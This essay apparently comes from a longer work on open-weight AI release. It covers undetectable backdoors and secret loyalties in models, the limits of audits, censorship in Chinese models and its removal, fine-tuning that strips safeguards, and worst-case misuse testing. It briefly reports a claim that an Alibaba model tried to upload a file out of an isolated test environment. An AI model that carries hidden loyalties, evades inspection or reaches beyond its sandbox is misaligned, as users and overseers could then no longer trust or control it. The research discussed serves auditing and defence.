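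They proved two main results. The first applies if the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The firm can then put a backdoor into any classifier, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one application that the altered and original versions would treat differently. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that secure digital signatures exist.

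The other result applies even if the bank has the complete model and all the training data. For two kinds of fairly simple classifier, no efficient test can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one. The proof for one kind assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain lattice problems, and the proof for the other assumes the same about planted clique, a problem about finding hidden clusters in networks.

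Inspectors who have only the finished model therefore cannot expect a test that certifies every classifier as clean. The theorem does not show that a secret loyalty in a large language model would be equally hard to find. A backdoor that does nothing until its owner presents a key leaves no trace in normal use, but inspectors can look for changes in behaviour caused by a loyalty that influences ordinary answers.

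A later theorem, in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), is more encouraging. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. To plant a backdoor, they must use these examples to teach the model which inputs should trigger it. A defender with the weights and as many examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by running the same training procedure, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models, attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

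This helps against an outsider who slips bad examples into a company's data, but much less against the company's own builders, who can also change the weights directly. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not provide these, and that attackers can make them rare.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. A builder could prove mathematically that it had correctly run an agreed training procedure with random numbers that someone else had supplied or verified. The proof would take considerably more computing than the training. The customer must also know which procedure to ask for, so the method suits a bank renting computers better than a public that relies on a frontier company's expertise.

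### How much many inspectors can add

Suppose that 100 inspectors examine a model independently, and each has a 2% chance of finding a hidden flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

In the earlier deterrence example, that would deter builders from seeking a prize of 100, but deterring them from seeking a prize of 1,000 would take 151 inspectors.

But the inspectors may not be independent. If they all run the same test, they all succeed or fail together, so 100 of them have the same 2% chance as one. A partial blind spot also greatly reduces the group's chance of finding the flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of their methods can detect the flaw, and that otherwise each inspector has a 4% chance of finding it. Each inspector's overall chance is still 2%, but the group's chance falls to 49%, and adding inspectors can't raise it above 50%.

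*AuditBench* reports blind spots like this. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 examinations, but a hidden habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it also had summaries from an automated testing tool called Petri, its successes fell to 37 on animal welfare and rose to 41 on deference. Inspectors who use different methods can therefore cover more than a larger group that shares one. Open release encourages this variety because the developer does not choose who inspects the model.

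Defenders also have some advantages against secret loyalties that they lack against accidental training flaws. The most important is that loyalties probably differ between companies. Someone who can tamper with training at one company probably cannot do so at all its competitors, so customers could give Claude, Gemini and GPT the same work and have them check one another. If one model favoured a hidden beneficiary, the other two should detect it. An accidental flaw is more likely to affect all three, because the companies use similar training methods.

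Davidson's proposal for cross-checks between companies also relies on independence, so it fails if one person or government has infiltrated every company. Two products built on the same open-weight model would not be independent either, even if different companies sold them.

Auditors also have the advantage that few people could plant a secret loyalty or have one planted on their behalf. The most worrying candidates are senior officials and the heads of AI companies, perhaps 25 people. Adding every insider with access to the training systems might bring the number to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors could test whether a model favours each of them, whereas nobody can list all the ways training might go wrong by accident. Defenders can also plant loyalties in test models, using the methods they expect an attacker to use, and look for telltale signs. There may not be any signs, but researchers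 at least know what they are trying to reproduce.

Finding a secret loyalty in a model may also reveal who planted it, and that person can then lose their job and their access. An accidental flaw has no culprit to remove, so it may come back in the next training run. Foreign intelligence services are harder to lock out, though exposure would harm them too.

Builders who use AI researchers to tamper with a model have to give them instructions, probably in fairly plain language, so the company's logs could contain the clearest evidence of the tampering. But those logs are not part of the weights, and executives who plan to misuse a system may control who reads them.

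### Political censorship in Chinese open-weight models

Chinese models have given inspectors a real case to practise on. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines national unity or social stability. The rules are public, so a model that follows them does not have a secret loyalty in the full sense, but users still have to find out for themselves what a particular model will refuse, distort or leave out.

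Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five at most 2.8%. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, which points to censorship more than to weaker technology. Pan and Xu caution, however, that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the gap.

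In a more controlled test, Liu, Yu and colleagues (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026) asked models in English for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only where the activity was set. Four Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. For example, Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but would not do so for Chinese cities.

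The results of such tests also depend on the language and on what counts as a refusal. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so an inspector who tested only in English could miss much of the censorship. An inspector who counted only outright refusals would miss evasive answers. Liu and colleagues found that 23% of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese, and 2% of those in English, avoided the request without openly refusing, for instance by sending the user to official channels.

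American models are not a neutral standard for comparison. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, tested ten commercial models, most of them American (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). They refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Nobody has shown that a government arranged these differences.

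Anyone can do most of these tests by asking the model questions. Open weights also let outsiders find out whether a restriction is in the model itself or in a filter the company adds to its service. Liu and colleagues could not separate the two, but someone who runs the weights on their own computer bypasses the company's filter. DeepSeek's open releases also let outsiders compare its models. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to the training of DeepSeek's R1, refused only about 13% of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. Much of R1's censorship may therefore have come from elsewhere in its training.

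Outsiders with the weights can also try to remove the censorship. The American company Perplexity retrained a version of R1 to remove it, tested the result on a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched more widely. They wrote the beginning of the model's answers so that it would list forbidden topics, then used each topic to find more. The retrained model passed this test too, but when they compressed it to run on cheaper hardware, it started refusing again along Communist Party lines. As with XZ, people may run a different version from the one that was checked.

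A different approach worked better in a test by CTGT, a San Francisco company. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer was that the evidence showed they existed. Across 152 pairs of questions, the censorship did not carry over. CTGT tested only one pair of models and does not know why it got this result. It also has an interest in the result because it sells models made this way, although not from Chinese ones.

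### What only training data and records can show

Open weights let outsiders measure a bias and sometimes remove it, but they do not show where it came from. Waight, Yang and colleagues could investigate the source of a bias in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* because some training data is public. In CulturaX, an open collection of training text, they found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents overall, but up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

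They then gave an open-weight Llama model extra training on such material. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. They could not repeat the experiment on closed commercial models, so they showed instead that these models could complete distinctive phrases from state media and gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the training data would be. The study also shows that a model can come to favour a government without its builders intending it. An inspector with only the weights could easily mistake this for deliberate loyalty.

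Public training data also helps researchers test their inspection methods. Before applying their search to DeepSeek's model, Rager and colleagues tried it on Tulu-3, whose developers had published the data used to train it what to refuse. The search found more than 80% of the 36 topics in that data. Without such a test, an inspector who finds nothing cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or the method missed it.

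Holding anyone responsible requires records of who changed what and when. Freund used XZ's public history to connect the malicious files to several weeks of activity by one contributor. He concluded that this person was either involved or the victim of a severe break-in, which he thought less likely. By contrast, after Grok's responses began mentioning "white genocide", the public had only xAI's account of who had changed Grok's instructions.

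Published data and records are only as reliable as the people who publish them. A builder could leave out incriminating documents, and outsiders could be sure of catching this only by repeating the training or getting a proof of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues propose. Repeating the training is realistic for small models, but for frontier models it is far too expensive for most outsiders. In most cases they cannot even try, because the open releases that Mozilla checked did not describe their training data fully enough.

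## How open release reduces the builders' exclusive control

Open release can also protect people even if nobody finds what the builders have hidden. Builders who want to use a system against others need a lead over them, and they lose much of that lead if their opponents can run the same system.

### From a published file to rival versions

On 15 October 2026 Meta released the 816 billion weights of its model Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), people could download them from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Meta could then ask the four sites to delete their copies, but it had no access to copies on other people's machines.

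A builder also cannot silently change a model that others have copied. A downloaded file stays as it was, and its owner can check this by computing a short fingerprint that would almost certainly differ if a single number in the file had changed. In May 2025, someone altered Grok's instructions, which changed the bot's answers for everyone on X. A newspaper running its own copy of a model with its own instructions would not have been affected by such a change. But someone who uses an open-weight model through its developer's app is as exposed to these changes as a customer of a closed service.

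Most people don't want to run a large model themselves, but they can rent an open one from an independent host. Seven hosting platforms offered Muse Spark Open on its release day. A host has not paid for the training, so it can make money at any price above its running costs, and a developer that charges much more will lose customers to it. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a common capability index, at 60% of the price. DeepSeek had raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold the month before. Customers who objected could look for another host of the same model, rather than having to pay or switch models as customers of a closed service would.

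Independent hosts also make it hard for a builder to deny the model to its opponents. The builder of a closed model can cancel the account of a journalist or a rival politician. With an open-weight model, the builder would have to persuade every host to refuse that person, who could still run a private copy. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that an institution that controls access can start to see itself as the governor of the technology and not just its builder. He criticized Anthropic mainly for assuming that a decision was its to make, and less for the decision itself.

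Outsiders can also retrain their copies, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, so the builder is no longer the only one who decides whom the model favours. This matters because a copy retains whatever the builder trained into it. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim by Cohere, a competing AI company, that one of Alibaba's open models tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. That doesn't establish that anyone at Alibaba intended it. Someone who runs a copy can make such an attempt harmless by cutting the model off from the internet, while the customer of a closed service has to send the builder any file they want the model to process.

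Outsiders can also develop a rival version of open software, called a fork. In 2010, volunteers working on the office software OpenOffice did not trust its new owner, Oracle, so they copied the code and continued the project as LibreOffice. The possibility of a fork gives the owners of open software a reason to treat users well, even if nobody creates one.

Forking an AI model puts less pressure on its builder than forking ordinary software does. The programmers who forked OpenOffice to make LibreOffice could write the next version themselves. People who fork a model get its current weights, but they need another large training run, and the hardware for it, to keep up with the next generation. Without these, their version falls behind the builder's newer models.

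### The argument for spreading AI widely

The best case for open release is that it reduces the builders' advantage over everyone at once. Nobody has to predict which executive or official will turn out to be dangerous, or decide which opponents deserve help. Courts, competitors, foreign governments and opposition parties can all get the model on the same day, and they keep it if worse leaders later take over the company.

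Goertzel's *Transparent AGI* (2016) argues that openness would affect what kind of AGI gets built, as well as who controls it. He was replying to people who feared that open development would hand AGI to villains, and who focused on who should control a finished system. He argued that a company's commercial goals, even harmless ones, would lead its staff to overlook certain risks that a large and varied community would be more likely to notice. If a small, gifted and altruistic group could do better, he added, it could fork the open code and improve it.

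Goertzel accepted that secrecy could be reasonable if AGI depended on one simple trick and the people who knew it were trustworthy. But he expected a complicated system that took years to build, and thought that big companies, with their constant staff turnover, would not keep it secret for long. He said he had no decisive argument. His case relies heavily on his belief that open projects would produce safer AI, and his main evidence for this was the quality of large open-source projects such as Linux.

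Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, focuses on what people can do to protect themselves. He objects to plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they use it wisely, according to Unchained. Since 2023 he has promoted an alternative called d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks* lists as examples open-source vaccines and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else. Buterin wants such defences to keep pace with offence "in a way that is open and available to everyone", according to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*.

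If this worked, a lead in AI would be less useful to the builders who had it. A company whose private system is better than any other at breaking into computers gains little if banks, hospitals and armies have already used slightly older AI to repair the flaws that system could exploit. The repairs also protect people who never run a model themselves. But Buterin does not argue that developers should publish everything, and CryptoSlate reports that he also urges caution in developing AI.

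Hibbard supported open source, but in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) he rejected the prediction that many AIs of roughly equal power would exist side by side, which Brockman of OpenAI was counting on. Hibbard thought that only a few institutions would have enough computing power for the first human-level systems. These systems would earn money to pay for more intelligence, and latecomers would fall further behind.

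He wanted openness mainly so that the public could oversee those few systems. His example was Volkswagen, which could misrepresent what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret. He most feared AI that subtly persuades people in conversation on behalf of paying clients and eventually controls society. A copy of the weights would not reveal such a use. He expected governments, backed by public opinion, to find and stop secret projects. His argument therefore supports inspection and disclosure more than giving everyone a copy.

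### Fully open models from public institutions

Public institutions and non-profits also release open models. The Swiss national model, Apertus, came out in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Two federal universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, developed it with the national supercomputing centre. In the United States, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that has received federal research money, publishes the OLMo models. The largest version of OLMo 3, from November 2025, has 32 billion weights.

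The Allen Institute and the Swiss developers both publish their training data and code, so a group that forks either model can retrain it differently as well as adjust the finished model. Neither developer depends on selling access to its model, so each has less reason than a company to stop publishing.

Neither Apertus nor OLMo 3 is close to the frontier. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, about 16 times as many as the larger Apertus and 34 times as many as the largest OLMo 3. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wrote in October that without two new American models, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western open-weight model. Apertus and OLMo would therefore also have been worse than all of those Chinese models. They give public institutions some independence and preserve model-training skills outside companies,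 but they would be a weak defence against builders who misused a frontier system.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Raschka measures the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December only because 29 days had passed. Ergo was 177 days behind. Earlier open models show no steady trend in their gaps at release, which were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

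Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026, according to the findings listed in its *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* used 17 tests to measure how long after a closed model an open one first reached each level of performance. The gap was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on some of the public questions, which would have inflated their scores. The longer figure has problems too, because the hosts that testers use to protect private questions sometimes run open models badly.

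A comparison by Amazon (2026) supports the same conclusion. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company had kept out of the training of its own model, Ergo, Kimi scored 58.6, Opus 85.3 and Ergo 65.4. Amazon has an interest in these results, but they are not very flattering to Ergo. Three months is therefore probably near the low end of the true gap for practical work.

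The gap also varies by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. This is a problem for Buterin's strategy, since people who use open models to find flaws in their own software would be up to seven months behind a company that wanted to attack it.

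None of these figures includes the time during which builders use a model internally before they sell it. Suppose that they have it to themselves for *h* months, and that open models are then *g* months behind the public frontier. The builders' lead over people who rely on open models is *h* + *g*. If AI makes research go *s* times as fast, this lead is worth about

*s*(*h* + *g*)

months of progress at the old pace. With two months of internal use and a public gap of three months, the lead is five months at today's pace. It would be worth 15 months if research went three times as fast, and 45 months at the ninefold pace in Davidson's extreme scenario.

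This assumes that the time gap between the leading company's model and open models stays the same. It might shrink, because developers of open models would also use AI to speed up their research. But the leading company would be using a better model, probably with more hardware, so the gap could also grow.

Open models currently give a ministry much more protection against a company cutting off its AI than against an attack using that company's best system. If the company cuts off access, the ministry needs only a replacement that can do its work. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks on which Anthropic built its business. To defend itself against the company's best system, however, the ministry needs a model that can compete with it.

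### Who has the computing power

Publishing a model's weights does not give everyone the hardware to run it. At one byte per weight, Muse Spark Open needs 816 gigabytes of memory. Meta says it runs on two top-end Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each. A small business or a wealthy enthusiast could afford these machines, but Ergo would not fit on them at one byte per weight. Mozilla found that the best open model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top of its index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. In Mozilla's survey, developers named infrastructure and computing costs more often than any other obstacle to using open models.

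Someone who can run the best open model can still run only a few copies. The owner of two desktop computers would have a tiny fraction of a leading company's AI workforce, even with the same model.

Renting hardware helps, but its owners are often AI developers too. Amazon and Google distribute Muse Spark Open through their cloud services, and both build competing models. Amazon has also optimised Ergo for its own chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it unclear how easy the model would initially be to run elsewhere. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, wrote in a piece published by the AI Now Institute (2026) that open-source software arguably did decentralise power, but that its virtues "do not cleanly map on to AI". She thinks AI companies are benefiting from a reputation that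 open-source software earned.

Training a rival model takes much more hardware than running one, though later developers may need far less computation than earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored about the same on Epoch's index with roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation. Even so, a run of that size would occupy 1,000 chips for about 168 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a plausible figure for recent data-centre hardware. A government or a well-funded company can afford this, but a group of volunteers like the one that created LibreOffice generally cannot.

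### Harm from a system that someone else runs

A fork is a good remedy for people whose own software serves them badly, but it does much less to protect them from software that others use against them. Someone who runs an unbiased model at home no longer has to rely on a company's biased assistant, but the company can still use that assistant to influence the neighbours' votes. If builders gained control of an army, a private copy of their model would not enable anyone to resist it.

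Supporters of openness can argue that good AI helps people anticipate and prepare for attacks. This argument is most convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair flaws in advance. AI might also help people recognise propaganda, but only if they want to check. The argument is least convincing when the builders' power comes from money, weapons or political office.

The good record of open-source software is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it may partly reflect which organisations choose openness. Users can abandon an abusive open project, which gives its owners a reason to behave well. But organisations that plan to abuse their users are less likely to publish their code.

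### Keeping the best model or ceasing to publish

This protection depends on what builders choose to release, and many large developers publish one model while keeping a stronger one closed.

| Company | Model with open weights | Stronger closed model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
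| Meta | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Wonder (October 2026) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) |

OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after its open model, gpt-oss-120b. The open model scored about nine points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, slightly more than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

Meta has changed direction twice. It published its most capable Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only as a closed service. In August it released a small open model, Muse Glimmer (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes the October release of Muse Spark Open as a reversal. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training.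 Meta had already released version 1.3 by then, and a few days before the October release it had introduced Muse Wonder, a closed model that is stronger still.

Meta's licence also limits what rivals can do with the weights. Companies that earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement before they can offer the model in their products, and all users must accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms extend to modified versions. Lambert expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. Still, the large, law-abiding companies best able to build a serious rival version are also the most likely to obey the licence.

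Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without open weights in November 2026. Stan presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as closed too. Moonshot, by contrast, published its flagship's weights after cutting data on hacking, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, the first open-weight model it developed itself.

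The builders whose exclusive access would be most dangerous are the least likely to release their models voluntarily. Companies that are behind have good commercial reasons to publish, since free weights attract customers who would otherwise choose the leader, but the leader has more to lose by publishing. On the index that Mozilla used in September 2026, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open. A company that now publishes its best model might stop if it took the lead.

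In an essay that Cryptonewz summarises, Buterin proposes to "mandate more diffusion" by forcing companies to share their technology. This would stop builders from keeping a model to themselves just by not publishing it, but a government would have to know the model existed and be willing to require its release.

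## How open release helps other misusers and rival developers

A government might have good reasons not to require open release. Publishing a model gives it to everyone, including people its builders would have refused as customers, and nobody can take it back.

### Why safeguards in published weights do not last

The developer of a closed service can train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and close suspicious accounts. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people who run the weights themselves can leave out the filters, and the developer has no accounts to watch. Only the safeguards in the weights remain, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo these in any model, so a developer can only make removing them laborious. People have already adapted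 thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Adapted open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Developers also can't undo their own mistakes in a model once they have released it openly. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same for downloaded copies of its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

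Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional", because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot close a published one. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. They recommend stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones. They also warn that retraining a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards.

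Tse and colleagues think that the largest open models mainly help misusers who have plenty of money and expertise, because these models are expensive to run and retrain. This conclusion is plausible, although it benefits Z.AI, which publishes such models. Hardware costs keep most criminals from using a frontier model to attack, but they also keep most people from using one to defend themselves. Smaller models don't have this cost barrier, and they improve every year.

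### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They trained a version that almost never refused unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. They then tried to make the model as good as possible at hacking and at biology relevant to weapons.

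They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The adapted gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing.

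Training on 264 hacking challenges brought no clear improvement. None of the models, including o3, could break into OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Most of the adapted model's failures came from problems such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the adapted versions stayed below the High level in both fields.

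These tests were more realistic than the usual practice of counting how often a released model refuses, because they assumed that the refusals would fail. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and part of its case for release was that other open models were already about as capable in biology. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in that reasoning, since a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly more capable than the last. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued.

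### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some, they first removed documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about hazardous biology.

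The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Models with safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the limit for the best of these added safeguards at several hundred steps.

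However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood a combination of attacks. The tests also used exam-style questions, which are only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Filtering may work less well for other models or other kinds of misuse. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

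A safeguard that is ten times stronger than the alternatives can still be cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time. This assumes that the attacker has suitable data and the skill to train a model, and some attackers would lack one or both.

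They also ran their own experiment on models that learn patterns in proteins instead of text. When they removed viral proteins from the training data, the models became worse at predictions about viruses but stayed about as good at those about other proteins. Restoring the lost ability in the largest model, with 3 billion weights, cost at most about $80. These tests measured predictions, not the ability to cause harm.

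The cost of recovery rose with model size, so filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger models. As a rough illustration, recovery in a model the size of Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, would cost about $29,000 if the cost grew in proportion to size, which many criminal groups could afford. If the cost grew with the square of size, it would be about $11 million, which few could afford. Nobody has tested filtering at anything like this scale, and language models may behave differently from protein models.

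### How soon open models reach a dangerous level

The results for gpt-oss are weak evidence about the models people can download now. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system it launched in July 2025, as having High capability in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. Even if the gap was a full year, the best open models had probably caught up with ChatGPT Agent in general ability by about July 2026. Whether they have caught up in dangerous biology depends partly on what their developers filtered out of the training data.

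The hacking results are just as dated. By Barry's measure, the best open model at hacking in October matched closed models from about March or April 2026. If that gap stays the same, people will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed models in the summer of 2027. Until then, the companies that run those closed models can refuse to help attackers, and defenders can use the models to find and repair flaws. An organisation that takes a year to install repairs would still be exposed when a comparable open model was released.

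Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but for the reasons Casper and colleagues give, this may no longer limit the model once other people retrain it.

### Alexander's and Bostrom's arguments against openness

The best-known arguments against openness predate these experiments and concern rival developers more than criminals. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), written days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a group in the 1920s that fears one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. The group invents a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and sends instructions to every household. But a bomb built slightly wrong destroys half the world, and such mistakes destroy all of it within a week.

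He described AI development as a race between a careful "Dr. Good" and a careless "Dr. Amoral", who works faster because he skips the safety tests. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and get far enough ahead to have time for testing. But if Dr. Good publishes his work along the way, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the system on before the tests are finished.

Alexander accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. His objection depended on a hard takeoff and on safe AI being difficult to build, the same two conditions Sutskever named to Musk about two weeks later. Alexander also thought misuse by builders was the smaller danger. He expected the government to break up a company long before it became a rival, and he thought rule by a technology executive would be nowhere near as bad as human extinction.

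His confidence in the government looks less justified now, because police and armies may come to depend on the AI of the company they are supposed to restrain. His comparison with extinction also leaves out probability, since a smaller disaster can deserve more attention if it is much more likely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader. Suppose the leader needs six months to add and test controls after the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a two-year lead can wait and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind. The more rivals there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without the controls. The same applies to controls that make a system less effective,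 for example by slowing it down a hundredfold.

Bostrom also doubted the hope of OpenAI's founders that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same published design might all share a flaw. Attack may also be much easier than defence for some technologies. If anyone with advanced AI could cheaply engineer a devastating microorganism, and protection against it was very expensive, each additional independent group with that ability would make the release of such a microorganism more likely.

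He conceded that openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. Outsiders could also contribute more to safety than to performance, because developers find it easier to fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He therefore favoured partial openness, in which developers would publish their safety methods, goals and governance but might stop publishing their science and code as they got close to very advanced AI. But he noted that a developer who can stop publishing at any time has made no credible promise to share. OpenAI's retreat from openness is an example.

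Other critics applied these arguments to OpenAI. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI had made Google's DeepMind more dangerous by becoming its close competitor, and that OpenAI's published results could help unknown organisations that cared less about safety than either lab. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna described disagreement among safety researchers and wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

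### How well Hibbard's replies hold up

Hibbard replied in 2008 that good developers would outcompete bad ones, and that their systems would take over the job of stopping harmful AI. Hibbard also expected progress to be gradual. People would have plenty of time to get used to talking computers and household robots before human-level AI arrived, and even then the AI might need to learn from the world for years or decades before it improved explosively.

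In 2016 Hibbard replied to Alexander that whoever built the first human-level AI would already be using enormous computing resources fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden jump. He also argued that intelligence depends on knowledge, which a system can gain only as fast as it can interact with the world. Larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron, which suggested to him that making an artificial brain much bigger might be difficult.

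His prediction of gradual progress has held up fairly well. The public has had years to get used to chatbots, and the leading companies have stayed within a few months of one another. But he was probably wrong that each system would need a long education, because anyone with the weights can copy a trained model, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. AI also does a growing share of AI research, so the pace of the past few years is weak evidence about the next few.

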